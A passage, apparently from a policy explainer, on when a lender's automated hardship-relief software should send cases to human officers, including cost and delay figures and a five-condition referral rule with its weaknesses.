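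The customer's claim to be heard doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone who may lose a home can reasonably want to explain the situation to a person who can act on it, even if the decision stays the same. This justifies offering a conversation, but not requiring one for all 500 customers, most of whom have already received the help they asked for. If 50 accept, the reviews cost $2,000. To avoid adding errors, the officer should reverse a high-confidence decision only for a reason they can state, such as a new fact or a mistake in the file.

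Reviewing every request would also delay help. At half an hour each, 500 reviews take 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one officer's time. A customer whom the software could have helped in a minute might miss another repayment while waiting. The lender can avoid most of this delay by letting the software approve requests immediately and having officers check refusals, with debt collection paused until they finish. Approvals can also do harm because interest usually continues during a repayment pause, so customers should be able to change the arrangement later.

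### A combined referral rule

The rule below is a synthesis of the evidence and examples so far. ASIC has not issued or endorsed it. A firm would refer a case if any one of the five conditions applied:

| Condition | How a firm could apply it | Why confidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Use a threshold based on the costs of review and error for that kind of decision | This is the part that confidence handles well |
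| Unfamiliar data | Look for cases with few similar predecessors, or a new type of document or product | The score may be unreliable |
| Severe or irreversible outcome | Review refusals of hardship relief, account closures and large payments to new recipients | One kind of error may do far more harm than the other |
| Signs of vulnerability | Act on any mention of violence, serious illness, bereavement or pressure from a third party | Important facts may be missing from the file |
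| Customer request | Accept a request through any channel and in any wording | The customer may know what went wrong, and may want to be heard |

For the 500 hardship requests, the rule might select the 100 refusals and 60 approvals in which the customer seemed vulnerable, had unusual circumstances or asked for a person. The 160 reviews would cost the lender $6,400. In the 60 approved cases, the officer would try to improve the help, and the customer would keep the relief already granted unless there was a clear mistake.

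The conditions have weaknesses too. Software that searches messages for signs of vulnerability will miss customers who don't mention their problems, so staff also need to be able to refer cases. Referral on request favours people confident enough to ask. Referring unfamiliar cases may also send more people from small groups into a slow queue, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that referral by confidence already affects small subgroups disproportionately. The lender could give those cases priority so they don't wait longer than others.

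If officers can't keep up, the lender should first refer fewer low-confidence cases where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as a small increase in a credit limit. A customer who is about to lose a home should not have to wait behind these cases.
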